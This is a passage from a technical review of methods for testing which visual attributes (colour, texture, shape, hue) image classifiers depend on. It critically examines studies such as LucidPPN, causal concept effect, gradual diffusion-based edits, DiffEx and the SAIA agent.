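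Ge and colleagues also used the encoders to describe classes absent from the training images. For each attribute, they found the known classes with the closest features. A zebra resembled horses and donkeys in shape, tigers and piano keys in texture, and pandas and penguins in colour. These descriptions are more detailed than a percentage, since "coloured like a panda" also indicates the colours involved.

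### People and reduced images

In the human experiment, 109 people gave 3,270 answers. Each question showed one reduced image and two example photographs of every class in the subset, and the participant chose a class. Ge and colleagues recruited participants through a public link, which they also sent to students and machine-learning researchers at several universities.

The right-hand column of the table gives the results. Ge and colleagues conclude that people and the engine both mainly use particular attributes to recognise particular classes. The best attribute in each subset is indeed the same for both, but the evidence for texture is weak. If the questions were split equally among the nine combinations, each percentage is based on about 363 answers. The difference between 40.0% for texture and 33.1% for shape then has a standard error of about 3.6 points, or more if answers from the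 same person tend to be similar.

They also describe people's performance as similar to the encoders', but accuracy differed greatly. On the shape subset, people recognised 16.8% of the colour images and the colour encoder recognised 71%. The encoder had trained on hundreds of scrambled images per class and could learn from faint regularities, while the participants presumably had little or no practice with such images.

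A larger problem is that the experiment can't show which attributes people use when they look at a whole photograph. If someone can name a boat from its depth map, the map contains enough information to identify a boat, but the same person might recognise the boat in a photograph mainly by its white paint or the sea around it. Someone who fails to recognise a scrambled image of a lemon may still depend heavily on yellow when the outline is visible too. To find out, the researchers would have to start with whole photographs and remove or change one attribute, as Burgert and colleagues did.

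### LucidPPN's two branches

In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) object that existing attribute scores don't show which colour matters. Their network, the Lucid Prototypical Parts Network, compares each part of a photograph with a prototype, handling colour separately from shape and texture, and displays the colours involved.

One branch, ShapeTexNet, is a modern CNN that receives the photograph in greyscale. It outputs a coarse grid of values between 0 and 1 for each part of each class, such as the head of a Lazuli Bunting, a small North American songbird. A high value in a cell of that grid means that the shape and texture in that area of the photograph closely resemble those of a bunting's head.

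The other branch, ColorNet, receives the colour photograph shrunk until each grid cell is a single pixel. It has six layers of 1×1 convolutions, which are filters that cover one pixel at a time. ColorNet therefore computes its output for each cell from only that cell's red, green and blue values, so it cannot detect an outline or a pattern that extends over several cells.

ColorNet and the greyscale branch both receive brightness, so either could use the darkness of a crow. Pach and colleagues tested a version whose ColorNet received only hue, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.5% to 81.1% on birds and from 95.0% to 94.1% on flowers. Brightness and saturation therefore seem to add little to what ColorNet contributes.

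The network multiplies the two values in each cell and takes the largest product in the grid as the resemblance for that part. It then averages over the parts to get the class score. In an example for the Lazuli Bunting, one part has a resemblance of 0.8 for shape and texture and 0.9 for colour, so its combined resemblance is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. The other three parts come to 0.90, 1.00 and 0.81, and the class score is

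$$\frac{0.90+1.00+0.81+0.72}{4}\approx 0.86$$

The network multiplies the colour resemblance by the resemblance in shape and texture, so a poor colour match can cancel a good match in shape and texture. If the colour resemblance of the first part were 0.1 and its shape and texture resemblance 0.8, the product would be 0.08. A perfect colour match only leaves the shape and texture value unchanged.

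A high colour resemblance therefore doesn't mean that colour decided the answer. Suppose a rival species has the same resemblance as the bunting for shape and texture, 0.8. If the rival's colour resemblance is 0.2, the products are 0.72 for the bunting and 0.16 for the rival, and colour separates the two species. If it is also 0.9, both products are 0.72 and colour makes no difference. The bunting's numbers are the same in both cases, so a person also needs to see the rival's to tell whether colour mattered.

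Pach and colleagues used masks from another network, PDiscoNet, to make corresponding prototypes cover the same part in every class, so a person can compare heads or bellies across classes. They also trained ShapeTexNet, the greyscale branch, to classify as well as possible by itself. This probably reduces the measured effect of colour, because the model learns to rely mostly on that branch.

For each prototype, the display shows five grey patches, a bar of colours and five coloured patches. The bar comes from the ten training patches with the highest combined resemblance, so it can include colours that happen to surround the relevant spot. ColorNet's output depends on only three numbers, so a researcher could show a prototype's colours more directly by running the network on a dense sample of all possible colours and plotting which ones match.

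### How much colour adds to accuracy

The natural comparison is PIP-Net, which doesn't separate the attributes. Nauta suggests that some of its prototypes may represent a colour, such as bright blue, rather than a part of the object. The table also includes two of Pach and colleagues' control networks. The single branch has the same design as ShapeTexNet and the same help with parts, but receives colour photographs.

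| Network | Birds | Flowers | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 95.0% | 79.4% | 91.6% |
| ShapeTexNet (greyscale only) | 80.4% | 93.6% | 78.6% | 91.7% |
| Single branch (colour photographs) | 86.6% | 95.6% | 82.7% | 91.9% |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 91.8% | 80.8% | 88.2% |

LucidPPN does better than PIP-Net on cars and flowers but worse on birds and dogs. Adding ColorNet to ShapeTexNet raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.8% on birds and from 93.6% to 95.3% on flowers, but left it at 91.7% on cars. Pach and colleagues attribute the result for cars to the same car model being sold in many colours.

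LucidPPN's gain of 1.4 points on birds and colour's 58% contribution in the Humanoid Vision Engine are compatible because they measure different things. The engine's figure divides credit among three encoders that all receive some useful information. LucidPPN's figure is the accuracy gained by adding colour to a greyscale branch that can already identify four out of five birds, so colour can be largely replaceable there despite getting most of the credit in the engine.

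LucidPPN also seems to capture only part of what colour could add. The single-branch network scored about 6 points higher on birds with colour photographs than its greyscale version did. LucidPPN recovered less than a quarter of that gain, probably because ColorNet receives no information about how colours are arranged, such as a yellow bar beside a black one.

Pach and colleagues also changed the hues in the bird photographs at random and rescaled each pixel to keep its brightness the same. This avoids the shift in grey levels that an ordinary hue rotation causes. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. ShapeTexNet stayed at 80.3%. Its greyscale input should hardly have changed, so this result confirms that the alteration worked as intended, but we can learn little about the network from it.

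LucidPPN did less than 2 points better than ShapeTexNet with the correct colours, but almost 9 points worse with the wrong hues. Wrong colours can reduce accuracy more than missing ones because a low colour resemblance from ColorNet rules out the correct species even when the shape matches. The loss of accuracy after a hue change therefore overstates how much LucidPPN needs colour to recognise ordinary birds.

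The single branch showed a similar difference in a small test with cars. Pach and colleagues changed photographs of the Lamborghini Aventador, which is typically red in the dataset, to green and yellow. In 24 cases, the single branch mistook the car for a Lamborghini that is usually green or yellow while LucidPPN got it right, and the reverse happened in 3 cases. Colour photographs had raised the single branch's accuracy on cars by only 0.2 points, yet it sometimes followed colour when the colour was misleading. The Aventador was chosen as an example, so the counts don't show how common this is among the 196 car models.

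### The two user studies

In the first user study, 90 online workers, 30 for each network, answered ten questions about bird photographs. For each question, they saw the prototypes for the network's two most probable species, without any numbers, and had to say which species the network had chosen. This tests simulatability, and guessing would give 50% accuracy on average.

Participants were right 60.0% of the time with PIP-Net, 67.9% with LucidPPN and 69.9% with the single branch. The advantage of LucidPPN over PIP-Net has a one-sided p-value of 0.044, so a two-sided test would not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the single branch did at least as well without separating colour, Pach and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to aligning the prototypes with the same parts in every species.

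The number of prototypes also differed. LucidPPN always showed four per species and PIP-Net between one and four, so PIP-Net's participants often had less information. The study used only photographs that the networks had classified correctly, so participants who chose the species that looked most like the bird would often have been right, even without understanding the network. Including the networks' mistakes would have made the test much harder.

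The second study tested the separation of colour from shape and texture. Forty workers in two groups, presumably of 20 each, rated from 1 to 5 how much colour influenced LucidPPN's answer for ten photographs. Both groups saw the grey patches, the colour bar and the coloured patches, but only one saw the resemblance values. Pach and colleagues counted colour as important if LucidPPN was right and ShapeTexNet wrong, and as unimportant if both were right. About half the photographs were of each kind.

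Participants who saw the pictures without the values were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, even though the display was designed to separate colour from shape and texture. Those who also saw the values were right 60.9% of the time (one-sided p = 0.016). This is fairly good evidence that the values help, though participants who had them still misjudged colour's influence in about four cases out of ten. Pach and colleagues are right that a colour score alone doesn't show which colour matters, but people in their study needed numbers to judge better than chance whether colour mattered.

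### What a built-in separation gains and loses

The main advantage of these designs is that the network itself separates the features. Researchers don't have to choose how far to shift the hue or how strongly to blur an image, and the network never has to classify artificial images unlike those it was trained on. In LucidPPN, the greyscale branch cannot respond to a hue change that leaves grey levels unchanged, whatever it learned in training. Experiments with altered photographs cannot give that kind of guarantee for an ordinary network.

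Processing the inputs separately doesn't establish how much each one contributes to a decision, as the conflicting results for the engine's texture subset show. It also lowers accuracy. Compared with the single branch, LucidPPN loses about 5 points on birds and 3 on dogs, but less than 1 on cars and flowers.

*Shape Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out of Distribution Robustness* (2024) describes a compromise called Shape-Texture Adaptive Recombination. A shared network feeds separate heads for shape, texture and a mixture less biased towards either, and another component adjusts how much each head contributes for each image. Those adjustments could serve as local scores, but the heads share the same features, so how well they separate shape from texture depends on how well the training worked.

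The most serious limitation is that these methods can't examine an existing classifier. Someone who wants to know why a hospital's network labelled a mole as malignant can't find out by training LucidPPN on the same images, because the new network may have learned to use different attributes. Ge and colleagues suggest that their engine could help correct a model's wrong bias on some datasets, such as the texture bias of most CNNs trained on ImageNet. The engine can show which attributes help distinguish ImageNet's classes, but not which of them a particular ResNet-50 uses.

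Replacing existing classifiers with such networks would avoid this problem, but few people have done so. *Challenges and Future Research Directions for Part-Prototype Models* (2025), a survey of 53 papers, finds that networks based on prototypical parts are not yet widely adopted and often come second to black-box models.

LucidPPN also processes texture and shape together in one branch, so it can't help resolve the dispute over which of them CNNs use. Pach and colleagues plan to separate them in future work. That will be harder than removing colour, which can be done with a standard greyscale formula. For example, if one of the engine's texture patches is large enough to show the pattern on a car door, it may also show the handle's shape.

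## Changing one property of a single image by degrees

To examine an existing classifier, researchers have to alter its input. Fixed filters change the whole photograph, but an image generator can blacken a dog's fur when instructed and leave most of the rest unchanged. It can also darken the fur in small steps, which show when the classifier's output starts to change.

### The causal concept effect

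Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the measure on which the later work builds. A concept is anything a person can name in an image, such as a car, a pair of glasses or the colour red. Its causal concept effect is the classifier's average output when someone makes the concept present, minus the average when someone makes it absent:

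$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the output for image $I$, and $do$ means setting the concept $C$ deliberately while keeping everything else the same. Without $do$, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. If most street photographs with bicycles also show cars, a classifier will give "bicycle" higher scores on photographs with cars even if it ignores cars. Erasing the cars would show that they don't affect the scores.

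Goyal and colleagues tested this on drawings of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. A program could repaint each bar exactly, so the researchers knew the true effect of colour. In a second test, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers.

| Concept | Share of images with it, by class | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited originals | No editing |
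|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The last column compares images with and without the concept as they are, and it overstates the effect every time. In the first row, the network did not use colour, but the comparison still gave 0.21.

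The two columns before it are estimates for cases where nobody can repaint the image exactly. Both use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The first compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds an image from such a list plus labels for the class and the concept. For "generated pairs", the second network generates two images from the same random list, one with the concept and one without. For "edited originals", the first network compresses a real image and the second rebuilds it with the concept label switched.

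Only the version with edited originals can explain a particular image, and it was usually the less accurate of the two in these tests. In the three rows of the table with a true effect, its estimates were about half of that effect or less, though in another test with the pasted object it estimated 0.29 for a true effect of 0.33. The low estimates may have arisen because the compressed list still carried some of the old colour or object. On coloured digits, both versions gave estimates close to the true values.

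The single-image version works like the attribute scores described earlier. One classifier learned to tell women from men using photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a face with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman", which fell to 0.40 after the autoencoder removed the glasses, so the effect was 0.48. For a classifier trained on more balanced photographs, removing the glasses from another face lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

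Goyal and colleagues also suggest two checks on the generator. Switching the class should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless label should have none. On the coloured digits, switching the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and switching the meaningless label had an effect of 0.003. They note that passing these checks doesn't prove the estimates are right, but failing suggests they are badly wrong.

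*CEBaB* (2022) applies such checks to text. It supplies pairs of texts that differ in one concept, so researchers can compare the actual change in a language model's output with the change an explanation method predicts. Most of the methods it tested did no better than a simple baseline.

### From one step to many

Comparing a classifier's outputs only with a property present and absent can miss the property's effect entirely. Suppose someone edits a photo of a young person so that the hair gradually changes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might give "old" a probability of 0.2 for brown hair, 0.6 for grey and 0.2 for white, since young people sometimes dye their hair platinum. The first and last outputs are equal, but the mean absolute change per step is 0.4.

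Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, turn this idea into a score that they call the expected property gradient magnitude. For $N$ versions of an image, in order of how far the attribute has changed, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\nabla_x F(I_{x_i})\right|$$

where $F$ is the classifier's output and $\nabla_x F$ its slope at version $i$. By default they take the slope from the neighbours on both sides, $(F_{i+1}-F_{i-1})/2$, and use the single neighbour at each end. The three outputs for the hair then have slopes of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the score is 0.27 instead of 0.4. Either way it detects the effect that the end-to-end difference missed.

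A score of 0.01 means the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. The score depends on the number of steps, so an output that rises from 0 to 1 scores about 0.1 over ten steps and 0.01 over a hundred. A sudden jump and a steady climb of the same height also get the same score, so the curve is worth looking at too.

To make the versions, Penzel and Denzler use a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each stage, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the written instruction ($e_c$) and once without it ($e_0$), and combines the two:

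$$\bar{e}=e_0+s\,(e_c-e_0)$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At 0 the instruction has no influence, at 1 it has its ordinary influence, and higher values exaggerate it. If the estimate for some value is 0.3 without the instruction and 0.5 with it, a scale of 5 gives 1.3. Raising the scale in small steps produces a series of images in which, for example, a dog's fur gradually gets darker. A separate setting, held fixed within a series, controls how closely the result resembles the original photograph.

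The guidance scale measures how strongly the model follows the instruction, not how dark the fur is. In the examples in their preprint of the same title (2025), the fur of different animals turned dark at different settings, and the classifiers changed their answers at different settings too. Plotting the output against the fur's measured brightness would make the horizontal axis easier to interpret.

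Random fluctuations in the output can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times, compute the score for each shuffled series, and call the original score significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores are as extreme.

This test depends on the order of the outputs, and we can learn little from it about how much they change. If ten outputs rise evenly from 0.100 to 0.109, their mean absolute step is 0.001, while a random order would give about 0.0037 on average. Of the 3,628,800 possible orders, only the rising and the falling one have a mean step that small, so the result is highly significant even though the output changes by less than one percentage point. A classifier's output usually changes smoothly when its input does, so we should expect significant results for many attributes that hardly matter.

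### Dark fur and dark backgrounds

For their first test, Penzel and Denzler trained the same CNN three times to tell cats from dogs, once on ordinary photographs, once on only dark cats and light dogs, and once on only light cats and dark dogs. They used a vision-language model to sort the photographs by fur colour and checked the results by hand. The two biased networks could use fur colour to tell the animals apart, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the test photographs reversed the pattern.

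They then took a photograph of a light-furred dog and darkened first its fur and then the background.

| Network trained on | Score for fur | Answer changed? | Score for background | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

Both biased networks changed their predictions as the fur changed, while the unbiased one kept predicting "dog". But its fur score is only about 10% lower than theirs, so for this photograph the predictions distinguish the networks much more clearly than the scores do.

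The length of the example series suggests why. If it has 92 images, as the preprint reports, the biased networks' outputs moved by about 1.0 in total, which fits a single switch from one animal to the other. The unbiased network's output moved by about 0.91 in total, but its probability for "cat" never passed 0.5, so it must have gone down as well as up. The score adds up movement in both directions, so an output that wavers can look almost as dependent on fur colour as one that switches completely.

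All six scores in the table are significant, including the 0.00006. That score amounts to a total movement of roughly half a percentage point over 92 images, which is too small to conclude that the background mattered to the network's answer.

Testing more photographs distinguishes the networks more clearly. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set, the mean score was 0.0015 for the unbiased network, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

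They also tested how well the score and heat maps each indicate whether an edit changes the network's answer. For the heat maps, they measured how much the map changed between the original and the edited photograph. They chose the threshold that gave each method its best accuracy. For the network trained on dark cats, their score was right 84% of the time and six heat-map methods were right 59 to 68% of the time. For the one trained on dark dogs, the figures were 82% and 57 to 67%. For the unbiased network, they were 86% and 85%.

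This comparison favours the score. Computing the score requires running the network on every edited image, which already shows whether the answer changed, whereas someone using a heat map has to infer this from where the network responds. A better comparison would have included the difference between the first and last outputs, which uses the same kind of information as the score and might have done just as well. The result does support the narrower claim that heat maps are a poor guide to whether fur colour decides the answer.

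### Skin lesions, hair and toy animals

In photographs of skin lesions, coloured patches sometimes lie beside harmless moles, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "harmless". Penzel and Denzler trained four types of network on images in which half the harmless moles had patches, and four more on images without patches. They then blended patches into ten photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, using five patches per photograph and gradually changing each patch from invisible to opaque.

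| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

Here the networks' scores differ by a factor of about 9 for ResNet18 and more for the others. As the patch appeared, the average output of the biased ResNet18 crossed from "melanoma" to "harmless", which would be a dangerous mistake in a clinic. This result is easier to trust than the one for fur, because the researchers knew exactly which pixels they had changed. But a patch has a colour, an outline and a smooth surface, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Grey patches of the same shape would show whether colour was responsible.

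Penzel and Denzler also tracked the score during training. They trained eight types of network to classify faces as young or not, and after each pass through the training photographs, they measured the score by turning the hair grey in a photograph of one young person. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had higher average scores than networks that started from random weights. For DenseNet121, the score rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the network classified the original photograph correctly every time. Two copies of a network saved a few passes apart can therefore give the same answer for an image but have very different attribute scores.

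For the last experiment, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable instead of generating images, and gave the photographs to CLIP. At each angle, they measured how similar CLIP rated the photograph to ten written descriptions of each animal. Similarity to the correct animal was highest when the toy stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. The wrong animals' scores came closest to the correct animal's score near those low points.

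A full turn ends on the view it started from, so comparing only the first and last images would show no difference, and the steps in between are needed. The experiment is relevant to shape, although orientation isn't one of the five attributes, because an elephant has a very different outline from the front than from the side. With three toys, we can't tell how general the pattern is. But the photographs are real, so no generator could have altered the toy by mistake.

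### Edits that change more than the instruction asked

That advantage matters because the generator often made mistakes when it edited backgrounds. The preprint's instruction was to darken or brighten the background and leave the fur unchanged. In one failed example, the background barely changed and the animal changed more. In another, the background changed correctly but a different animal appeared. A classifier that changes its answer after an edit like that may be correct.

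Penzel and Denzler suspect that background edits were rare in the generator's training data. They also cite a theoretical result that a model can correctly learn the distribution of its training images without learning which features of a scene cause which others. They conclude that a person has to check the edits. For the preprint's fur experiment, they selected and checked the images of ten cats and ten dogs by hand.

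For the larger background test in the preprint, Penzel and Denzler replaced the generator with a simple filter that darkens or brightens pixels more the closer they are to the edge of the photograph. This assumes that the animal is in the centre. With strong settings, the unbiased network classified some of the dogs as cats. Penzel and Denzler suspect this happened because the filter also affected the animals.

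Checking by eye will catch a replaced animal but may miss subtler changes, and some side effects are unavoidable. Turning a striped tabby black removes the texture of its stripes and reduces its contrast with a dark sofa. Turning a white cat black changes lightness far more than hue. A high score for "fur colour" therefore can't be attributed to any one of the five attributes, even if the generator has followed the instruction perfectly.

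The generator may also leave its own traces, such as slightly different fine detail over the whole image. Goyal and colleagues used a meaningless label, and a similar control could work here. A researcher could give the generator an instruction that should change nothing, raise the guidance scale through the same steps, and subtract the resulting score.

### Searching through a tree of attributes

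Penzel and Denzler's method needs someone to name the attribute first, so collars go untested if nobody suspects they matter. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) introduces DiffEx, a method that names the attributes automatically.

DiffEx begins with a vision-language model, which receives a few images of, say, birds and produces a tree of attributes. "Beak" branches into beak colour and beak shape, and beak colour into yellow, black, orange and so on. A diffusion model then edits a set of photographs to add an attribute, and the method computes

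$$I(s)=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C(g(x_i,s))-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C(x_i)\right|$$

where $C$ is the classifier's score for the chosen class and $g(x_i,s)$ is photograph $x_i$ with attribute $s$ added. Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx keeps only the most influential branches at each level and follows those further. It keeps a more specific attribute only if its influence is greater than that of the branch it came from.

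This saves time but can miss edits that have a large effect. If editing the beak in general has little effect, the search never tests a yellow beak, even if that specific change would have a large effect. It's also unclear how a generator should edit a broad category like "mouth features", which doesn't specify a particular change.

The final version's formula also misses some effects because opposite changes cancel out. It averages the changes across photographs and then takes the absolute value, whereas Kazimi and colleagues' 2024 preprint averaged the absolute change for each photograph. If an edit raises the score by 0.3 for half the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the preprint's formula gives 0.3 and the final version's gives 0.

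The colour of the upperparts influenced a bird classifier most, followed by head colour and beak shape. Six of the top ten attributes were colours. This broadly agrees with the 58% contribution of colour that Ge and colleagues found for birds, but colour may rank high partly because generators recolour feathers more reliably than they reshape wings. In a classifier for cats and dogs, DiffEx found that a collar, which few people would have listed in advance, made "dog" considerably more likely, perhaps because more of the dogs in the training photographs wore one.

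In a user study, participants looked at the output of different methods for the bird classifier and chose which attribute each output showed. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx (an older method that trains a new generator for each classifier) and 53% with Grad-CAM heat maps. The result shows that people can recognise the edits, but not that the classifier depends on the attributes.

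Participants also rated how well the edits changed one attribute and left the others alone. The average rating was 3.2 for both birds and faces, presumably on a scale from 1 to 5. That is mediocre for a method whose rankings depend on each edit isolating its attribute.

### An agent that forms its own hypotheses

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) use an agent, SAIA, instead of a fixed list. SAIA is a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that chooses experiments and writes the code to run them. It can look up the real photographs that a classifier scores highest, generate new images, edit existing ones and record the resulting scores.

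Suppose SAIA has to find out what a teddy-bear detector depends on besides teddy bears. It proposes several hypotheses, tests them and settles on one, for example that the detector also depends on educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then describes ten images of teddy bears in such settings and ten of teddy bears elsewhere. An image generator produces the images, and the detector scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA checks which images scored unexpectedly and starts again. Here, it found that the highest scores came from images of a child playing with the bear. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about three dollars.

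To check SAIA's conclusions, Li and colleagues built 130 models with dependences they had programmed in. Each combines an object detector with a program that detects an attribute. The model outputs the object detector's score if the attribute is present and reduces that score by a set proportion if it's missing. With a reduction of 90%, a bird model that depends on beaches might give 0.8 to a gull on the sand and 0.08 to the same gull in a field.

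The benchmark covers colour better than the other visual attributes in this reference, with 25 models that respond more strongly to, for example, red buses or green umbrellas. Six more depend on whether an object is wood or ceramic, which is partly a difference in texture. The rest depend on the setting, the state of an object, or the age and sex of the people shown. No model depends on contrast, saturation or shape, so the benchmark doesn't test whether SAIA could detect those.

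A language model judged whether SAIA's description or a rival method's was closer to the truth. With the 90% reduction, it chose SAIA's 59 to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, which is a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference. One rival was an agent that had the same tools but did not re-examine its conclusions, and another picked the best of ten such agents. Re-examining failed predictions therefore seems to help more than repeated attempts do. Newer language models might do better overall.

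Li and colleagues also built ten models with two planted attributes each. Five gave a full score only to images with both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both in four of these models. The other five needed only one of the two attributes, and SAIA found both in just one of these models. The agent without self-reflection never found both.

The models that need only one of two attributes resemble the tomato classifier, which could use either colour or outline. Removing the wood from a bench on a beach changes nothing, because the beach is enough, so testing one attribute at a time can give negative results for both. Li and colleagues think that SAIA probably stopped once it had found one attribute, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the five cases it found neither. For the bench, it settled on traditional park benches with backrests in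 natural settings, which is close to both attributes but includes neither.

The image generator was another source of error. When Li and colleagues made it ignore half of SAIA's requests, SAIA detected the fault in 80% of the affected trials. In another test, a tie detector depended on the wearer being a man. The generator almost always produced a man when prompted for a person in a tie, so the wearer's gender rarely varied. SAIA still found the dependence on gender but needed more rounds.

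These planted dependences are cleaner than those a network learns from data. A trained classifier may use an attribute for only some images, or respond to something that has no short description. The cats-and-dogs networks and Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars are more realistic because the networks learned their dependence in training. The true effect was also known for the bars, so they can test whether a method measures the strength of a dependence correctly, while the 130 models mainly test whether a method can name the attribute.

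Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two widely used models and checked its findings on real photographs. SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. On generated images, the average similarity to "teacher" was 0.22 with a classroom and 0.17 without. The difference was smaller on real images, at 0.25 and 0.23. For YOLOv8, a model that detects objects in street scenes, SAIA reported that pedestrians score higher near a crosswalk. The average score was 0.54 near a crosswalk and 0.33 elsewhere on generated images, and 0.49 and 0.07 on real ones.

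The real photographs confirm that the scores differ, but comparing them has the problem that Goyal and colleagues set out to solve, because the photographs without crosswalks were not made by erasing crosswalks from the others. Photographs with a crosswalk may also show pedestrians closer to the camera or in better light, and either could account for much of the difference between 0.49 and 0.07.

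## Whether scores for different attributes can be compared

In the revised study by Nauta and colleagues, the white pelican scored 2.25 for hue and 1.01 for shape. The hue score comes from changing the picture's hues and the shape score from bending the picture, so concluding that hue mattered about twice as much as shape requires several assumptions. The two changes must be equally strong, and each must alter only its own attribute. The altered pictures must not confuse the network merely by being strange. The effect of changing one attribute must not depend on whether another is intact. These assumptions hold only roughly in practice, but some comparisons are still possible when they fail.

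### Three scales for the strength of a change

A hue shift is measured in degrees, a blur in pixels and a shuffle in squares per side. A researcher needs a common scale to call two of them equally strong. That scale could measure the change in the pixels, the change people see or the change in the model's features.

The pixel scale is the easiest to compute. Rotating the hue of the blue pixel (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) by 60° moves its three values a distance of 0.45, and so does converting the pixel to grey. The scale doesn't depend on the model, but it has little to do with how much a picture's appearance changes. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by the largest possible amount, but the pattern looks the same to a viewer.

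Researchers need human viewers to build a scale based on visible change. They could show the original beside the altered picture and adjust each perturbation until, say, 75% of viewers notice a difference. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of images made to fool classifiers, covers several colour-based alterations, including one that shifts hue and saturation but keeps the HSV value fixed. Its participants passed a screening for colour blindness, since the visibility of a change depends on the viewer. Thresholds also don't settle how to compare larger changes, because a hue shift at ten times its threshold may not look as strong as a blur at ten times its own.

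Nauta and colleagues adjusted all five perturbations to the same mean distance in the model's latent space. This has the advantage of basing the comparison on the network itself rather than on pixels or human perception, but it partly removes the difference that the scores are supposed to measure. Suppose that turning the hue by 36° moves photographs the target distance in network A, and that network B has a latent space of similar size but responds to hue only a fifth as strongly. If B's response grows in proportion to the angle, B needs a turn of 180°. B then receives five times the hue change, and its hue score can be as high as A's. If B were any less sensitive, no turn would reach the target, because 180° is the largest possible change in hue.

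The calibrated scores still depend on the direction in which a change moves the features. Two changes can move the features equally far, but one may move them away from a prototype while the other leaves their distance to it unchanged. Prototypes of the same network can still reasonably be compared, because all 2,000 are tested on the same altered photographs. Comparing attributes is a problem, because the calibration made the network's responses to them equal in size. The low scores for saturation and contrast therefore mean that these changes moved the features in directions that hardly changed their distance to the prototypes, not that the network barely responded to them.

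The settings keep some information that the scores lose. If one network needs a hue rotation of 36° and another needs 72° to move photographs the same fraction of the typical distance between unrelated photographs, the second network is less sensitive to hue. Researchers should therefore publish the settings as results, alongside the scores.

Equal means also hide differences between photographs. Changing the hue alters almost every feather of a blue bird but leaves pure white unchanged, so the white pelican's high hue score must come from its orange parts, faint tints in its plumage or the background.

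Another common approach is to vary every attribute over a wide range. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) made random changes to ImageNet photographs and counted how many correct answers became wrong in each of 36 models. They rotated hue by up to 180° in either direction and multiplied saturation and contrast separately by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9. For BEiTv2, a vision transformer, the error rates were 7.7% for hue, 1.2% for saturation and 1.5% for contrast. For four CLIP models that differed only in their training data, they were 10.8 to 16.1% for hue and 2.2 to 4.1% for saturation.

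Hue appears to matter about four to seven times as much as saturation in these models, but much of the gap is probably due to the ranges over which the two were varied. Half of the random hue changes exceed 90°, while half of the saturation changes are fairly mild, with factors between 0.55 and 1.45. The ResNet-34 that Kihara and colleagues tested classified 62.4% of greyscale photographs correctly and averaged 61.8% over ten hue angles, one of which was the unaltered photograph. Removing saturation completely, which also removes hue, therefore lowered that network's accuracy about as much as rotating the hue did.

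### Half the texture against most of the shape

The bilateral filter that Burgert and colleagues used left about half the texture in their photographs, while their 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy from the filter and 72% from the shuffle. These losses can't show that the network depends more on shape than on texture, because the shuffle removed a larger share of the shape than the filter did of the texture.

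Dividing each loss by the amount removed doesn't solve the problem. It assumes that losses grow in proportion to the amount removed, and that removing half the texture is equivalent to removing half the shape. The first assumption looks doubtful, since the same network lost 8% of its accuracy with a 2 by 2 shuffle, 17% with 3 by 3, 45% with 4 by 4 and 93% with 8 by 8. The texture filter caused a loss slightly above 17%, so whether shape or texture ranks higher depends on the grid size.

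Some attributes can be compared without a common scale. The ResNet-50 lost only 8% of its accuracy when greyscale conversion removed all the colour, but 20% when a filter removed about half the texture. If removing all of one attribute does less damage than removing part of another, the second probably matters more, at least for these photographs. The conclusion that texture matters more than colour here is therefore safer than the conclusion that shape matters more than texture, but it could still be wrong if the filter did most of its damage by changing something other than texture.

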